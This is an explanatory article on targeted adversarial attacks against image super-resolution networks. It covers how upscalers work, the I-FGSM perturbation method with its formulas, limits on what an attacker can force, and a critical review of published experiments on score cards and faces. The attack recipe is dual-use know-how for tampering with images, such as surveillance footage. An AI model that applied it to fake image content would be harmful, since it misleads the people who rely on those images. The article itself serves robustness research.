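# Targeted adversarial attacks on image super-resolution: forcing an upscaler to produce a chosen image

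## Super-resolution and the idea of a targeted attack

A targeted adversarial attack on image super-resolution is a slight change to a small image that makes an enlarging program produce a picture the attacker chose. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) altered a small photograph of a score card showing the number 87 so that a neural network enlarged it into one showing 89.

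Super-resolution turns a small image into a larger, more detailed one. Choi and colleagues list video streaming, surveillance, medical diagnosis and satellite photography among its uses. An upscaler is the model that takes a low-resolution (LR) input and estimates the high-resolution (HR) image, the detailed picture that a better camera would have recorded. Researchers usually have the HR image because they make the LR input by shrinking a large photograph, but users have only the LR input.

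### Why a small image has no single enlargement

Much of the research uses a scale factor of 4, which replaces each input pixel with sixteen output pixels. If the shrinking step simply averaged blocks of sixteen grey pixels, rearranging the pixels in a block would not change the average, and neither would brightening one pixel while darkening its neighbour by the same amount. Sixteen pixels with 256 possible values each allow 2¹²⁸ patterns, while the single LR pixel has only 2⁸ values, so on average 2¹²⁰ patterns share each value. Nearly all of these patterns are static that no camera would record, and a good upscaler rules them out, but more than one realistic picture can remain.

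*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) searched the output of a face generator for images that shrink to a given LR input, and found visibly different faces for the same input. Mathematicians call such a task ill-posed because the data do not determine a single answer.

The amount of ambiguity depends on the picture and the noise. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) blurred images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, shrank them to 12 by 12 pixels and trained networks to restore them. They kept every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the digits missing from its training set. This was possible because no two MNIST images shrink to exactly the same LR image. A network trained on LR images with random noise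 added turned a shrunken 4 into a 9. The noise was small (a Euclidean length of up to 0.6 over the whole image), but the closest pairs of LR digits were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. An attacker who may alter the LR image slightly could cross such a gap on purpose.

The same researchers tried satellite images, where the upscaler has to turn 10-metre pixels into 2.5-metre ones. They edited a detailed image to make buildings in good condition look run-down, and kept only the part of the edit that disappears when the image is shrunk. The result still looked realistic, so no upscaler can determine the condition of those buildings from the LR image alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, the houses only blurred. Houses of that size affect the LR image, so an upscaler whose output is consistent with its input has to put something there.

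An upscaled image respects its input, or is "consistent", if shrinking it gives back the LR input. A consistent image can still be false, as the 9 was even though shrinking it gave back the shrunken 4, to within the noise.

### Four kinds of upscaler

Bicubic interpolation is the simplest method still in wide use. It computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby input pixels, with weights from a fixed formula. It needs no training, but it adds no detail and the result looks soft.

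A second family consists of neural networks trained on pixel error. The training program takes an HR photograph, shrinks it, lets the network enlarge the small version, and measures the mean squared error between the network's output *a* and the photograph *b* over all *N* pixel values:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce this error, and repeats the procedure over many thousands of photographs. This training makes the network blur ambiguous detail. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a strand of hair is equally likely to be black (0) or light grey (200). A guess of 0 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, averaging 20,000. A guess of 100 gives 10,000 every time. The middle grey therefore has the lower average error, although neither possible photograph contains it. Menon and colleagues derive the general rule that, under squared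 error, the best output is the weighted average of all realistic images that shrink to the input. A better architecture cannot cure the blur, because the blurred image is the one that minimises the training error.

Researchers usually report the same error on a logarithmic scale, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

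A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. If every pixel differs by 8 grey levels, the MSE is 64, the ratio is 65,025 / 64 ≈ 1,016, and the PSNR is about 30 dB. With each additional 20 dB, the typical pixel difference is ten times smaller.

Researchers began training upscalers with generative adversarial networks (GANs) because they were dissatisfied with the blur. "Adversarial" here refers to the training method, not to an attack. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) presented SRGAN, in which a second network learns to tell upscaled images from real photographs while the upscaler learns to produce images that the second network mistakes for real ones. A blurred average is easy to spot, so the upscaler has to produce one sharp version. Another term in the training keeps the output close to the HR image,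 but it compares features computed by an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels. Ledig and colleagues then asked 26 people to score the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) on 100 test photographs at a scale factor of 4.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | Mean human score |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| Network trained on pixel error | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
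| Original photograph | (identical) | 4.46 |

People liked SRGAN's images best by a wide margin, but they had a higher pixel error than bicubic interpolation. SRGAN produces fur, grass and brickwork that look realistic but don't match the scene that was photographed. Ledig and colleagues warned that methods which invent finer detail might be less suitable for medicine or surveillance.

Diffusion upscalers generate detail by random sampling. *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement* (Saharia, Ho and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early one, SR3. It starts from an image of pure random noise and refines it in up to 100 steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise from the current image and the LR input, and the program removes part of that noise and adds a little fresh randomness. Different random numbers can therefore produce different pictures from the same LR input. On faces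 enlarged from 16 to 128 pixels wide, SR3 had a lower PSNR than a network trained on pixel error (23.04 against 23.96 dB). But when viewers compared its output with the real photograph, they picked the output as the better version nearly half the time, about as often as they would by guessing. SR3's consistency error was also slightly lower than that of the pixel-error network, and PULSE's was about sixty times larger than SR3's.

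Diffusion methods now dominate research on realistic upscaling. *DISRQAD* (2026), a collection of human quality ratings, covers ten diffusion upscalers and four others, and viewers judged some of the outputs better than the original image. Older kinds of upscaler are still used partly because diffusion needs much more computation per picture.

Whether an upscaler is deterministic matters a good deal to an attacker. Bicubic interpolation, pixel-error networks and many GAN-trained upscalers always give the same output for the same input, so anyone who has the model can check in advance what a victim will see. A diffusion upscaler's output can vary between runs, but the variation may be small in practice, since Saharia and colleagues noticed that SR3 gave nearly the same picture each time for a given input. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic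 Image Restoration*, proved that the closer a deterministic upscaler comes to perfect realism and perfect consistency with its input, the more sensitive it must be to small changes in that input.

### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

Early research on adversarial attacks focused on classifiers, programs that assign an image to a class such as "stop sign". NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines adversarial examples as altered inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The alteration is called a perturbation. To attack an upscaler *f*, the attacker adds a perturbation *δ*, an array of small numbers the same size as the image, to the LR input *x* and feeds *x* + *δ* to the upscaler.

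A budget, *α*, limits how far any pixel value may move, as a fraction of the full range. With *α* = 16/255, a pixel of value 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The budget also sets a minimum PSNR between the clean and altered inputs, about 30 dB for 8/255 and about 24 dB for 16/255. It doesn't determine whether a person would notice the change, because sixteen levels show up more easily on a plain sky than in foliage.

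The attacker uses the gradient to work out how to change the image, because trial and error would be too slow. Even a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values to adjust. For each value, the gradient gives how fast the attacker's score would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the corrections during training, produces all 30,000 numbers in a single backward pass. The attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that improves the score, computes the gradient again for the new image, and repeats this for a set number of steps.

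The attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient directly. NIST calls this white-box access a very strong assumption, useful chiefly for testing a system against the worst case. The assumption is fairly plausible for upscalers because researchers often publish their trained models. Choi and colleagues, for example, attacked networks that the original developers had released. Under black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on an available model and hopes that it also works on the target.

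Attackers can want two quite different things. For a classifier, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and a targeted attack only with the label the attacker picked. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, write the distinction in terms of distance, which makes it fit any kind of output. Applied to an upscaler, with *t* for the image the attacker wants to see, it becomes:

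untargeted: choose δ to maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

targeted: choose δ to minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖

Both attacks keep every value of *δ* between −*α* and *α*. The double bars measure the overall difference between two images. The two formulas differ by little more than a sign and a reference image, but the targeted attack is much harder in practice because there are far more ways to ruin a picture than to turn it into a particular other picture.

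Consistency further narrows the attacker's choice of target image. If an upscaler were perfectly consistent, the target would have to shrink back to the altered input, which is nearly the original input. An attacker could then turn a 7 into a 9, because the two differ in few low-resolution pixels, but could hardly turn a 7 into a face. Real upscalers are only approximately consistent, so this is a guide to which targets are easy, not a strict limit.

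### What counts as success when the output is an image

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the chosen label, but an attack on an upscaler can partly succeed. The upscaled image can move a third of the way toward the target, or reach it only in one corner. Choi and colleagues say the attack should make the output more similar to the target than to the true image, but this standard leaves open how to judge similarity.

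Image distance is the easiest measure to compute, but it is a poor one for this purpose. Choi and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that two images with a PSNR above 30 dB count as visually identical. A change of 8 levels in every pixel gives 30 dB, as calculated above, but so does a change of 80 levels in one per cent of the pixels, which is ample room for a digit. Because PSNR averages error over the whole frame, a faint haze and a new digit can get the same score. Iagaru and colleagues raise the same objection to such averages and measure error only in the region containing the detail in question.

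A more direct test is to ask people what they see, as Choi and colleagues did when they showed their altered outputs to 20 observers. This works well for a number on a card, because there is a right answer and the attacker's answer differs from it. It works less well for a facial expression, since honest observers may disagree about it. Testing with people is also slow, so these experiments tend to cover only a handful of images.

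A recognition program, such as a text reader or a face matcher, can score thousands of outputs, but it is itself open to adversarial perturbations. If a text reader returns 89, the upscaler may have drawn an 89, or it may have passed on a pattern that fools the reader while a person still sees 87. Only the first changes what the picture shows, although the second may do as much harm in an automated system. *VHA* (2026) describes a newer method for evaluating upscaled images in general. A model that handles both pictures and text generates questions and answers from the upscaled image and from the true one, then checks each set against the other image to find disagreements, which indicate altered or unsupported content. The method needs the true image, so an experimenter can use it but the victim of an attack can't.

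Most published attacks on upscalers have not tested whether an attacker can choose the output image. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a systematic review, found only three papers on super-resolution, all of which measured success by distance alone. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025) still described the aim of such attacks as degrading image quality more than changing meaning. A large drop in PSNR shows that the output is far from normal, but not whether the attacker could have chosen it.

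## How the attack computes its perturbation

The targeted attack on upscalers adapts the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) to fool image classifiers. The attacker needs the upscaler's weights, a target image and a limit on how much the input may change. Choi and colleagues start from the clean low-resolution input and repeat a short computation *T* times.

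### One step of the computation

Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so that one grey level is 1/255. Let *x₀* be the clean LR input, *xₙ* the image after *n* steps, and *x\** the target. In each step the attacker's program does the following:

1. It enlarges *xₙ* and measures the loss, which is the distance between the result and the enlarged target.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss, one number for every value in the LR image.
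3. It keeps only the sign of each number, +1 or −1.
4. It subtracts *α*/*T* times that sign from each value.
5. It clips the result: any value outside the range from 0 to 1, or more than *α* away from its starting point, goes back to the nearest allowed value.

In symbols:

L(xₙ, x\*) = ‖f(xₙ) − f(x\*)‖

x̃ₙ₊₁ = clip[0, 1] ( xₙ − (α/T) · sgn ∇L(xₙ, x\*) )

xₙ₊₁ = x₀ + clip[−α, α] ( x̃ₙ₊₁ − x₀ )

Choi and colleagues used *α* = 16/255 and *T* = 50 for both of their targeted demonstrations, so each step moves a value by 16/50 = 0.32 grey levels. A pixel at 120 drops to 119.68 if its gradient is positive and rises to 120.32 if it is negative. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the finished image rounds each value by up to half a level, which is more than one step of the attack.

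The gradient for one LR value is a sum over all the pixels of the enlarged image. Each output pixel contributes its sensitivity to that LR value multiplied by its remaining difference from the target. Output pixels that already match the target contribute nothing, so the attack works on the parts of the picture that are still wrong.

If the loss is linear in the input, the best step within the budget uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size. Let *gᵢ* be the gradient for value *i* and *δᵢ* the change to that value, so that the loss changes by Σ *gᵢδᵢ*. When no *δᵢ* may exceed *α* in size, this sum is lowest if every value moves by the full *α* against its gradient, which reduces the loss by *α* · Σ |*gᵢ*|. A pixel with a weak gradient should therefore move as far as any other, because thousands of weak contributions add up. Kurakin and colleagues' "fast" method takes one large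 step of this kind. In a real network the loss is not linear and the gradient is soon out of date, so I-FGSM takes many small steps instead.

### Step size and cost

With Choi and colleagues' settings, clipping to the budget never changes the perturbation. Fifty steps of 0.32 levels add up to exactly 16, so a value reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Each step in the other direction reduces the final change by 0.64 levels, so ten of them leave a change of 9.6. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of one grey level for a budget of 16, so their steps could add up to slightly more than the budget.

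The altered images stay well inside the budget. Choi and colleagues' untargeted attack on EDSR, a large network trained on pixel error, had a budget of 8 levels, but the altered inputs had an average PSNR of 41.37 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.2 levels.

A different schedule makes a stronger attack. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* compared three of them on LIIF, an upscaler that accepts any scale factor, and measured how far the attack pushed the eightfold enlargement away from the clean one:

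| Size of each step | PSNR of altered input (dB) | PSNR of enlarged output (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| *α*/*T*, fixed | 38.91 | 22.87 |
| *α*, fixed | 37.69 | 25.22 |
| *α*, *α*/2, *α*/3, … | 38.36 | 17.07 |

The shrinking steps did far more damage while changing the input by nearly the same amount. Fifty of them add up to 4.5 times the budget, so a pixel value can cross its whole allowed range and come back. These attacks were untargeted, but small fixed steps restrict a targeted attack in the same way, and the 2019 demonstrations probably achieved less than their budget allowed.

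The 2025 attack took between 4 and 28 seconds per image on a single graphics card, depending on the upscaler and the test images. Memory is a tighter limit than time, because Choi and colleagues' loss needs the entire enlarged image. On one test set, eightfold enlargement with that loss exceeded the card's memory. The 2025 method avoids this by computing the loss at only a few random points for each low-resolution pixel.

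### The difference one sign makes

For the untargeted attack, Choi and colleagues use the same update, but they measure the distance from the clean output *f*(*x₀*) and add the step instead of subtracting it. In earlier work on classifiers, Kurakin and colleagues likewise added the step to make the correct class less likely and subtracted it to make a chosen class more likely. They chose the class with the lowest predicted probability because they wanted more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

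An untargeted attack has to start from a slightly disturbed copy of the image, because at the clean image its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and has no usable gradient. *RefSR-Adv* (2026), an untargeted attack on upscalers that take a second, detailed photograph as a guide, uses such a random start and perturbs the guide photograph instead of the LR input. A targeted attack has a useful gradient from the first step, because the clean output is already some distance from the target.

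Targeted and untargeted attacks also weight pixels differently. In an untargeted attack, the output pixels that have already changed most contribute most to the gradient, so the attack keeps worsening the same pixels. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (2023) describes CosPGD, which counters this by giving less weight to pixels with a large error, so that the attack changes the others more. A targeted attack needs this less, because its loss already gives most weight to the pixels furthest from the target.

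### A small target or a large one

Choi and colleagues call *x\** "the target image", but their loss applies the upscaler to *x\** as well as to the perturbed input. Taken literally, this means *x\** is a small image, and the attack pushes the output toward the upscaler's enlargement of it. The attacker would make *x\** by shrinking a detailed picture of the desired scene.

A practical advantage of this is that the upscaler can produce *f*(*x\**), because that is its output for *x\**. It is still uncertain whether the upscaler will produce something similar from an input within the budget of *x₀*.

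The other option is to compare the output directly with a detailed target *t*, using the loss ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *t*‖. Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, did this for networks that sharpen blurred photographs. The attacker can then choose any picture as the target, including one with hairs and skin texture that the network never generates. In that case the loss can't reach zero, and part of the perturbation goes toward trying to match texture that doesn't matter to the attacker.

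Gandikota and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 500 steps, twice as many as their untargeted ones. They also replaced the plain gradient sign with Adam, an update rule that sets each value's step from its recent gradients. On the two networks that received only the blurred photograph, the attack turned a woman's face into a baby's with a budget of 4/255. For MPRNet, one of these two networks, the attacked outputs on face images matched the target with a PSNR of 26.80 dB, while its normal outputs matched the true photographs with 26.81 dB. The network therefore reproduced the false face about as accurately as it usually restores a real one.

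### Other goals for the same update

The update rule works with any loss that has a gradient, and an attacker will often care about only part of the picture. One option is a composite target, which copies the expected output everywhere except in one small region. Gandikota and colleagues made one by changing a speed-limit sign in a street scene from 30 to 90.

Changing the number on the sign was easier than replacing the whole picture, because the output outside the sign already matched the target before the attack began and only had to stay that way. The attack could not make either of two other networks, which receive a description of the blur along with the photograph, produce a whole new picture, even with a budget of 12/255. With the same budget, one of them turned the 30 into a 90, while the other showed barely a trace of the 90.

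A mask gives finer control. It is an array of ones and zeros that switches pixels on and off, and the attacker can apply one mask to the perturbation and another to the loss. Choi and colleagues used masks in an untargeted test. They perturbed only the central part of the LR image, half its width and half its height, and measured the damage only outside that area. The damage spread beyond the perturbed area, because a convolutional network computes each output pixel from a whole neighbourhood of input pixels. An attacker could use the same effect to change a digit partly from the background around it. To do so, the loss would count only the output pixels of the digit:

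L = ‖ M ∘ ( f(x + δ) − t ) ‖

Here *M* is 1 on the digit and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. This loss does not measure changes outside the digit, so a careful attacker would add a term that penalises them.

The attacker can also choose a class instead of a target picture. Ohayon and colleagues placed a classifier behind GFPGAN, a GAN-trained face-restoration network, and used I-FGSM to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class. Each step backpropagates the gradient of that score through the classifier and the upscaler to the LR pixels. They shrank photographs of faces to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise, and raised the score for "female" with *α* = 16/255 and 100 steps of 0.16 grey levels each. In a second experiment, they raised the score for the over-70 age group.

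Any output in the class satisfies this loss, so the search can settle on the nearest one. However, the attacker gives up control over the details and may fool only the classifier, not a human viewer. Ohayon and colleagues guarded against this by counting successes with a different classifier from the one they attacked. They also looked at the images, in which the attack had added features such as makeup and jewellery.

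Ohayon and colleagues also use a loss that pushes the output away from every image found so far. Repeating the search with this loss gives a series of different faces from almost the same LR input. They wanted to show the range of faces that fit the input, but an attacker who doesn't need a specific face could choose one from the series.

All these attacks leave the upscaler unchanged. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026), the attacker instead trains the upscaler to make a later classifier mistake one chosen class for another. The loss is similar, with one term for the wrong class and one for a faithful picture, but the training changes the network's weights. The attacker then has to get the victim to install the altered model, but does not need to perturb the inputs.

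### How much the upscaler has to amplify

Suppose the attacker wants to erase part of a digit, a dark stroke of value 40 on a background of value 200. The output must change by 160 grey levels, but a budget of 16/255 limits the change in each input value to 16. The upscaler must therefore amplify the change by a factor of 10, called the gain.

Simple enlargement methods come nowhere near it. If the program just copies each LR pixel into a block of sixteen, an output pixel changes by exactly as much as its source, so by 16 levels at most. Bicubic interpolation can do slightly better because some of its weights are negative. With the usual weights, the Keys kernel, a point halfway between LR pixels takes the following shares of its four neighbours along each direction:

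−1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16

The shares add up to 1, so a uniform grey area stays the same grey. To brighten an output pixel as much as possible, the attacker raises the neighbours with positive shares and lowers those with negative ones. The output then changes by the budget times the sum of the shares' absolute values, which is 20/16 = 1.25 in one dimension and 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625 in two. With a budget of 16 levels, no perturbation can move a bicubic output pixel by more than 16 × 1.5625 = 25 levels. This leaves the stroke at 65 at best, still far darker than its background.

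Neural networks have no such fixed limit. In Choi and colleagues' untargeted attack on EDSR with a budget of 8/255, the typical change in the output was about 16 times the typical change in the input, judging by their PSNR values (17.05 dB for the output and 41.37 dB for the input). A gain of 10 is therefore realistic for some networks. But erasing a stroke requires that gain in one particular direction, at particular pixels, while an untargeted attack can use whichever direction the network amplifies most. Choi and colleagues saw fingerprint-like patterns in most of the damaged outputs.

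### How many pictures are within reach

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Enlarging it fourfold in each dimension gives 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. The attacker can adjust only one input value for every sixteen output values that must match the target, so most target images are impossible to produce with any upscaler.

The attack can reach only a tiny fraction of possible output images. With a budget of 16 levels, each of the 12,288 input values can take at most 33 whole-number settings, so there are at most 33¹²²⁸⁸ altered inputs, a number with about 18,700 digits. A deterministic upscaler gives one output for each input, so it can produce at most that many images, while the number of possible 256 by 256 colour images has about 473,000 digits.

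The same holds if pixel values can vary continuously. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that if a network has fewer input values than output values, its outputs occupy zero volume in the output space. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives a short argument for any function with a finite Lipschitz constant, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The inputs can be treated as a flat sheet in a space with as many dimensions as the output, so small balls with arbitrarily little total volume can cover them. The function enlarges each ball by at most a fixed factor, so the total volume of the outputs is also arbitrarily small and must therefore be zero.

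The upscaler's possible outputs have zero volume in the space of images, but they could still come close to every image, as a long, tightly wound thread can pass close to every point in a room. Treating the upscaler as linear near the clean input gives a rough estimate of how close an attacker can get. The attacker can then move the output in 12,288 of 196,608 independent directions. If the target differs from the clean output by random static, the best perturbation removes on average only one sixteenth of the squared error, even with no limit on its size. This raises the PSNR between output and target by an imperceptible 0.3 dB.

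Attackers usually want a different digit or expression rather than static, however, and a network trained on photographs tends to produce pictures of that kind. In Ohayon and colleagues' experiment, GFPGAN turned 3,072 input values into 786,432 output values, a ratio of 1 to 256, and the attack could still add makeup to a face. The dimension count therefore rules out forcing an arbitrary picture, but it is little help in predicting whether an attack can produce a realistic variant of the same scene.

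A deblurring network has as many input values as output values, so an attacker can adjust one input value for every output value. An upscaler has fewer input values than output values. Gandikota and colleagues' deblurring experiment, which changed a woman into a baby, is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on a fourfold upscaler. On large images, the search can also stall well before it reaches the target, a problem known mainly from attacks on learned image codecs.

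### The simplest attack, without gradients

Before crediting the gradient with a success, an experimenter should try something much cruder. Shrink the target picture, subtract the clean LR input, clip the difference to the budget, and add it to the input:

δ = clip[−α, α] ( shrink(t) − x )

Computing this perturbation takes one line of code and no knowledge of the upscaler. If the difference between the downscaled target and the original input fits the perturbation budget at every pixel, the altered input is a small version of the target. Any competent upscaler will then correctly produce the target, so the attack is trivial.

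Fine detail can easily fit within the perturbation budget. Suppose a line in the detailed image is one pixel wide and 60 levels darker than its surroundings. If shrinking averages blocks of four by four pixels, the line covers a quarter of each block it crosses and darkens the low-resolution pixel by 15 levels. That is within a budget of 16/255, so the attacker can draw or erase the whole line. A stroke four pixels wide and 160 levels darker can fill a whole low-resolution pixel and darken it by the full 160 levels. Clipping reduces that difference to 16 levels, so the stroke appears at a tenth of its proper contrast unless the upscaler amplifies it.

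If an upscaler were perfectly consistent, only the shrunken *t* could produce *t* exactly, so this crude method would be the only one that could reach an exact target. The gradient would then help only when the attacker accepts many different pictures, such as any face with closed eyes, and needs to find one whose small version lies within the budget. Real upscalers are less consistent, so the gradient can search among more inputs that might produce the target.

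Choi and colleagues report no such baseline, and their results would be easier to interpret with one. In the experiment where 10 of 20 observers saw closed eyes, they took the original and the target from adjacent video frames. Such frames are mostly alike, and some of the difference around the eyes may have fitted within 16 levels, although Choi and colleagues note that the altered input still looked more like the original than like the target. The digits on the score card, which all 20 observers read as 89, were probably harder to fit, since printed strokes usually have strong contrast. In both cases, enlarging the altered input with bicubic interpolation would have been a quick way to test whether the new content appears without the neural network.

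### When the budget becomes visible

A larger budget makes every target easier to reach, but eventually people will notice the change to the LR image. Changing every value by the full 16/255 gives an input PSNR of 24 dB, well below Choi and colleagues' 30 dB rule of thumb for visually identical images. If each value either stays the same or changes by the full 16 levels, only a quarter of them can change before the PSNR drops below 30 dB.

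Kurakin and colleagues were less strict, keeping their budgets at or below 16 levels because they judged that people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all. But they were working with photographs for a classifier. A viewer may well magnify a 64-pixel thumbnail to see what it shows, which also magnifies the noise.

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* includes a survey in which 60 people judged whether clean or altered LR images had higher quality. They couldn't decide in 44 per cent of cases, preferred the altered image in 29 per cent and the clean one in 27 per cent. This is good evidence that the changes didn't look like damage, although the participants weren't asked to spot tampering. The changes were probably small, too. The paper's main experiments used a budget of 8/255, which is only four grey levels because LIIF stores pixel values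 from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. The targeted demonstrations of 2019 allowed changes four times as large.

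## Experiments that changed what the upscaled image shows

Two papers provide nearly all the direct evidence that a slight change to the low-resolution input can change what the upscaled image shows. In 2019, Choi and colleagues ran two demonstrations, each with one particular picture as the target, and asked people what they saw. In 2024, Ohayon and colleagues tried to make the upscaled versions of 1,000 faces fall into a target category and used a classifier to count how many did. Both groups had the upscaler's weights and used a perturbation budget of 16/255 in their main experiments.

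### Closed eyes and a changed score

Choi and colleagues took two adjacent frames from "foreman", a standard test video of a man's face. His eyes are open in one frame and half closed in the other. They altered a small version of the open-eyed frame so that 4PP-EUSR, a GAN-trained upscaler designed to balance realism with pixel accuracy, would produce something like the other frame. They judged that the upscaled image looked more like the frame with half-closed eyes than the open-eyed one. Of the 20 people who looked at it, 10 saw closed eyes.

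The score card experiment, in the supplement to the same paper, attacked ESRGAN, a GAN-trained successor to SRGAN. The attack changed a single digit, turning 87 into 89, and all 20 observers read the number as 89.

Choi and colleagues called their targeted attack a showcase, but warned more broadly that such attacks could mislead people or programs that examine enlarged images, for example to identify someone on a surveillance camera. The score card is good evidence that this can happen. How worried anyone should be depends on how often it happens, and two pictures are very little evidence of that.

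### What 20 observers can establish

A different group of 20 people might have answered differently. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true proportions that fit a count reasonably well. For the 20 out of 20 people who read the altered score card as 89, the interval is about 83 to 100 per cent. For the 10 out of 20 who saw closed eyes in the video frame, it is about 27 to 73 per cent.

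The result for the eyes is hard to interpret because Choi and colleagues do not report how many people saw closed eyes in the ordinary enlargement, which 4PP-EUSR makes from the unaltered frame. Eyes cover few pixels in a small image, so an upscaler might draw them too narrow even without an attack. If four of another 20 people had seen closed eyes in the ordinary enlargement, Fisher's exact test shows that a difference at least as large as 10 against 4 would arise by chance about one time in ten, which is too often to attribute the difference to the attack with confidence.

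A second control would have been to show observers the real target frame. The eyes in that frame are only half closed, so some observers might have called them open too, and 10 out of 20 could then be close to the best possible score. If observers had to choose between "open" and "closed", guessing would also produce 10 out of 20 on average.

These doubts hardly affect the score card result. If the observers had been guessing between only two numbers, all 20 would have picked 89 about once in a million tries. The ordinary enlargement probably did not already look like an 89 to everyone, although a control group would have settled this. Choi and colleagues asked only about the enlarged picture, so it is unclear whether people can still read 87 in the small one. If people can, a suspicious viewer could catch the change by looking at the original file.

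The intervals describe only how people respond to one picture, not how often the attack succeeds on other pictures. Choi and colleagues show one example per upscaler and do not report how many they tried. If the two examples were chosen at random and were the only attempts, two successes out of two would be consistent with any true success rate above about 16 per cent. Researchers seldom choose published examples at random, so even this lower limit is probably too high.

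Both targets were also similar to the original image, and Choi and colleagues did not report trying a very different one, such as another person's face.

Choi and colleagues also chose upscalers that favoured the attack. They report targeted attacks only on 4PP-EUSR and ESRGAN, which suffered most from untargeted attacks and were the only two of the eight networks in the study with GAN training. Their demonstrations therefore don't show whether an attacker can steer a network trained on pixel error.

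### Steering 1,000 faces toward a category

Ohayon and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger sample, the first 1,000 images from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, and used GFPGAN to enlarge them to 512 by 512. Most of the detail in the face therefore comes from the network rather than the input.

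The noise made the attack harder to notice. The attack could change any value by at most 16 levels, and random noise of this strength already changes about one value in nine by more than that. Ohayon and colleagues saw barely any difference between the original and altered inputs.

The attack aimed for the label "female". Ohayon and colleagues used a separate classifier for scoring, which labelled 61.2 per cent of the original photographs "female" and a similar share of GFPGAN's normal outputs.

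For comparison, Ohayon and colleagues trained a network called RRDB on pixel error alone, with the same faces and the same kind of damage to the images that GFPGAN's developers had used. RRDB has the same architecture as ESRGAN. The paper gives both the overall percentages and the share of faces whose label changed in each direction, which works out as follows for 1,000 faces:

| Upscaler | "Female" before attack | "Female" after attack | Changed from "male" to "female" | Changed from "female" to "male" |
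|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | 63.3% | 72.2% | 93 faces | 4 faces |
| RRDB | 59.1% | 56.9% | 53 faces | 75 faces |

The overall rise of 8.9 percentage points for GFPGAN understates the effect, because most of the faces already had the label the attacker wanted. The attack changed the label of 93 of the 367 faces that started out as "male", a success rate of 25 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 21 to 30 per cent). This is the closest figure in the literature to a success rate for a targeted attack on an upscaler. The attack failed on the other three-quarters of these faces, even though the attacker knew the network's weights and the faces were tiny and noisy.

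The best evidence that the attack steered GFPGAN is the direction of the label changes. Only four labels changed from "female" to "male", whereas many would have if the perturbation had merely disturbed the picture.

With RRDB, by contrast, the attack changed the labels of 53 of the 409 faces labelled "male" and 75 of the 591 labelled "female", or 13 per cent of each group. The share of "female" faces therefore fell, which surprised Ohayon and colleagues. They left the question for future work, but suspected that the classifier was unstable on faces it scored near 50 per cent. The equal rates fit that suspicion, because labels would change equally often in either direction if the attack only upset borderline cases. They also account for the fall, because more faces were labelled "female" to begin with and so more could lose that label.

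Ohayon and colleagues tested whether the blur in RRDB's faces was enough to make a classifier fail. Both of their classifiers gave more than 90 per cent of RRDB's unattacked outputs the same label as the original photograph, so they could still classify most of the blurry faces.

The comparison supports Ohayon and colleagues' expectation, based on their theorem, that realistic upscalers are easier to steer. But it doesn't isolate the effect of GAN training, because GFPGAN and RRDB also differ in architecture. Running the same attack on ESRGAN and RRDB, which differ only in how they were trained, would isolate that effect better.

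The success rate of 25 per cent also depends on the classifier that guided the attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024), which attacks networks that clean up X-ray scans, warns that an ordinary classifier can change its label without any perceptible change in the picture. Its attack therefore uses a classifier trained with adversarial examples, which pushes the search toward visible changes. Ohayon and colleagues used an off-the-shelf classifier. Part of their perturbation may have fooled that classifier without changing the face, and an adversarially trained one might have led the attack to change more faces.

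### Making faces older

For the age experiment, Ohayon and colleagues kept the budget and number of steps from the gender experiment and used a separate program to estimate each person's age.

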